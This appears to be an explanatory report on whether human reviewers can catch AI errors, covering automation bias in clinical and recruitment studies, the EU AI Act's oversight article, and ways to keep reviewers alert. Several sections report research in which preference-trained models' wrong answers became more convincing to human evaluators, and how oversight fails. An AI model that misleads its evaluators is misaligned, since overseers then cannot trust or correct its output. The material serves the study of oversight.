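Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. It raised their rate of correct decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it weakens the case for oversight by non-experts, because staying alert helps only reviewers who know enough to improve on the AI.

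### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

An alert reviewer can still approve a wrong answer if it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judged the output of two small models before and after the models were trained on human approval, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Human-preference leaderboards rely on the same kind of judgement. 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

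After the training, people approved wrong answers much more often, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and by 18.3 points on programming. People misjudged 58.5% of all the reading answers, right and wrong, up from 42.9%. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would have misjudged about 50%.

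Later work has cast doubt on the training but not on the measurements of the evaluators. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll estimate that the software cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they corrected this and other faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original figures still show how badly people under time pressure can judge some answers, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training makes people judge worse.

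Whether errors become harder to catch as models improve is the subject of Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They measured how well a reader can judge an answer after seeing the model's explanation, and called this error verifiability. They sorted answers by whether they were right or wrong, and by whether a rater judged them correctly without the explanation. The score is the rater's average accuracy with the explanation across these four groups:

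Verifiability = ¼ × (wrong, misjudged before + wrong, judged correctly before + right, misjudged before + right, judged correctly before)

The groups count equally, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if the model is right 95% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through successive stages of training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 points on school mathematics, but verifiability barely changed. When they compared seven models on five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have among the lowest verifiability, mainly because raters were worse at judging those models' wrong answers. Training on human preferences also seemed to make errors harder to spot. For one small model, raters who saw the explanation recognised 72% of the wrong school-mathematics answers that they had misjudged without it, and this share fell to 60% after preference training.

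The raters in these comparisons were language models. Zhu and colleagues checked them against 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems and found moderate agreement. The explanation didn't help the students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without it and 81% with it. A more accurate model also tends to fail on harder questions, where errors are hard for anyone to see. Sorting answers by how raters judged them beforehand only partly corrects for this.

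This supports the 2024 *Nature* comparison of 32 models, in which people often approved wrong answers. It also suggests that the translator could catch a smaller share of errors even if she read every answer as carefully as before.

### Testing people and AI together

A hospital can find out whether its staff catch an AI's errors by testing them with the AI, including on cases where it fails. Morey, Rayo and Woods did this with an early-warning tool for intensive care in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). According to their AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Each case came with the AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency,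 its notes on the patient's vital signs, both, or neither.

The researchers scored how well the nurses' concern separated emergencies from other cases. Nurses did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On this scale, a drop of 100% means nurses no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop means they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

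An average can hide such failures. Suppose the tool improves nurses' judgement by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 108% when it misleads them, which are the midpoints of those ranges. Its average effect would still be positive if it misled them in fewer than about 36% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve a tool that made nurses overlook emergencies they would otherwise have recognised. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with, but they lost that advantage when its predictions misled them.

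The researchers think this happened because the predictions changed how nurses saw the patient, not because the nurses were lazy, so telling nurses to try harder might not help. But most participants were students, each saw only ten cases, and they could not examine the patient as a nurse on a ward could.

Staff with more experience resist wrong advice better, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

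People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free. The comparison doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT or whether the course helped.

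People may also judge answers by how they look when there is a lot to check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. When asked about refunds for delayed buses, one chatbot wrote 1,551 words and another wrote 386, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief, although it was complete.

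Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the burden of checking grew. The evidence for this trend is weak because the evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their judgements all belonged to the research team, and the questions and evaluation forms changed in every round. The team also reduced the number of questions and simplified the forms over time, so the burden did not simply increase.

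### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

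These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers the translator's own tax questions would not normally count as high-risk.

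Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. Article 14 does mention automation bias, which partly answers that criticism, but making overseers aware of the bias does little if training and instructions don't prevent it. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A recruiter could know about automation bias, have full authority to override the AI and still miss nine errors in ten. Courts and regulators might decide that such oversight is not "effective", but they would need joint tests like the one with nurses to find out how many errors overseers miss.

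### When can non-experts still provide a useful check?

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, so a non-expert can supervise a far more capable model if its errors are easy to find. This works less well when the answer depends on judgement or when the error is something the model left out.

Tools can make more errors easy to find. Zhu and colleagues tested two methods that improved verifiability. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote its explanation, which exposed inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewritten explanation drew on an outside fact-check. Changing only the style of the explanation, or adding wording that matched the model's confidence, did not help. Raters needed new information, so for factual questions the quality of the fact-checker limits how much the tool can help.

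Employers can also organise the work so that reviewers stay alert. In the flight simulation, people became complacent when they had other tasks to do, so the association could set aside time for the translator to do nothing but review answers. It could also plant known errors and remove them before the answers go out. Planting eight errors per 100 answers would bring the total she sees back to about ten, and the share of planted errors she catches would show whether she is still paying attention. The finding that people stayed more alert when reliability varied gives this idea some indirect support. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case her catch rate would overstate how well she finds real errors.

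Professionals do not always copy what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which the paper presents as strong evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors caught its errors.

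More reliable automation also usually leads to better results. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites findings that people with highly reliable aids are faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones, and that aids below about 70% to 75% reliability can be worse than no aid. Giving reviewers a worse model to keep them attentive would therefore be a poor general policy, even if the recruiter experiment's small difference in accuracy were real.

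For low-stakes work, a very reliable model may need little review. If the translator spends two minutes on each answer, she needs 40 minutes to catch one error from the old chatbot and almost 17 hours with the new one. Spending 17 hours is a waste if a typical error costs a member $20. The association could instead have her spend the same total time on fewer answers. Suppose a tool picks out the 20 most doubtful answers in every 100, and these contain one of the two errors. With ten minutes for each answer, she might catch that error 80% of the time. She would then catch 0.8 errors per 100 answers on average, instead of 0.2, but the other 80 answers would reach members without any human check. If one of those could lead to a $50,000 fine, the association should send the question to a tax adviser.
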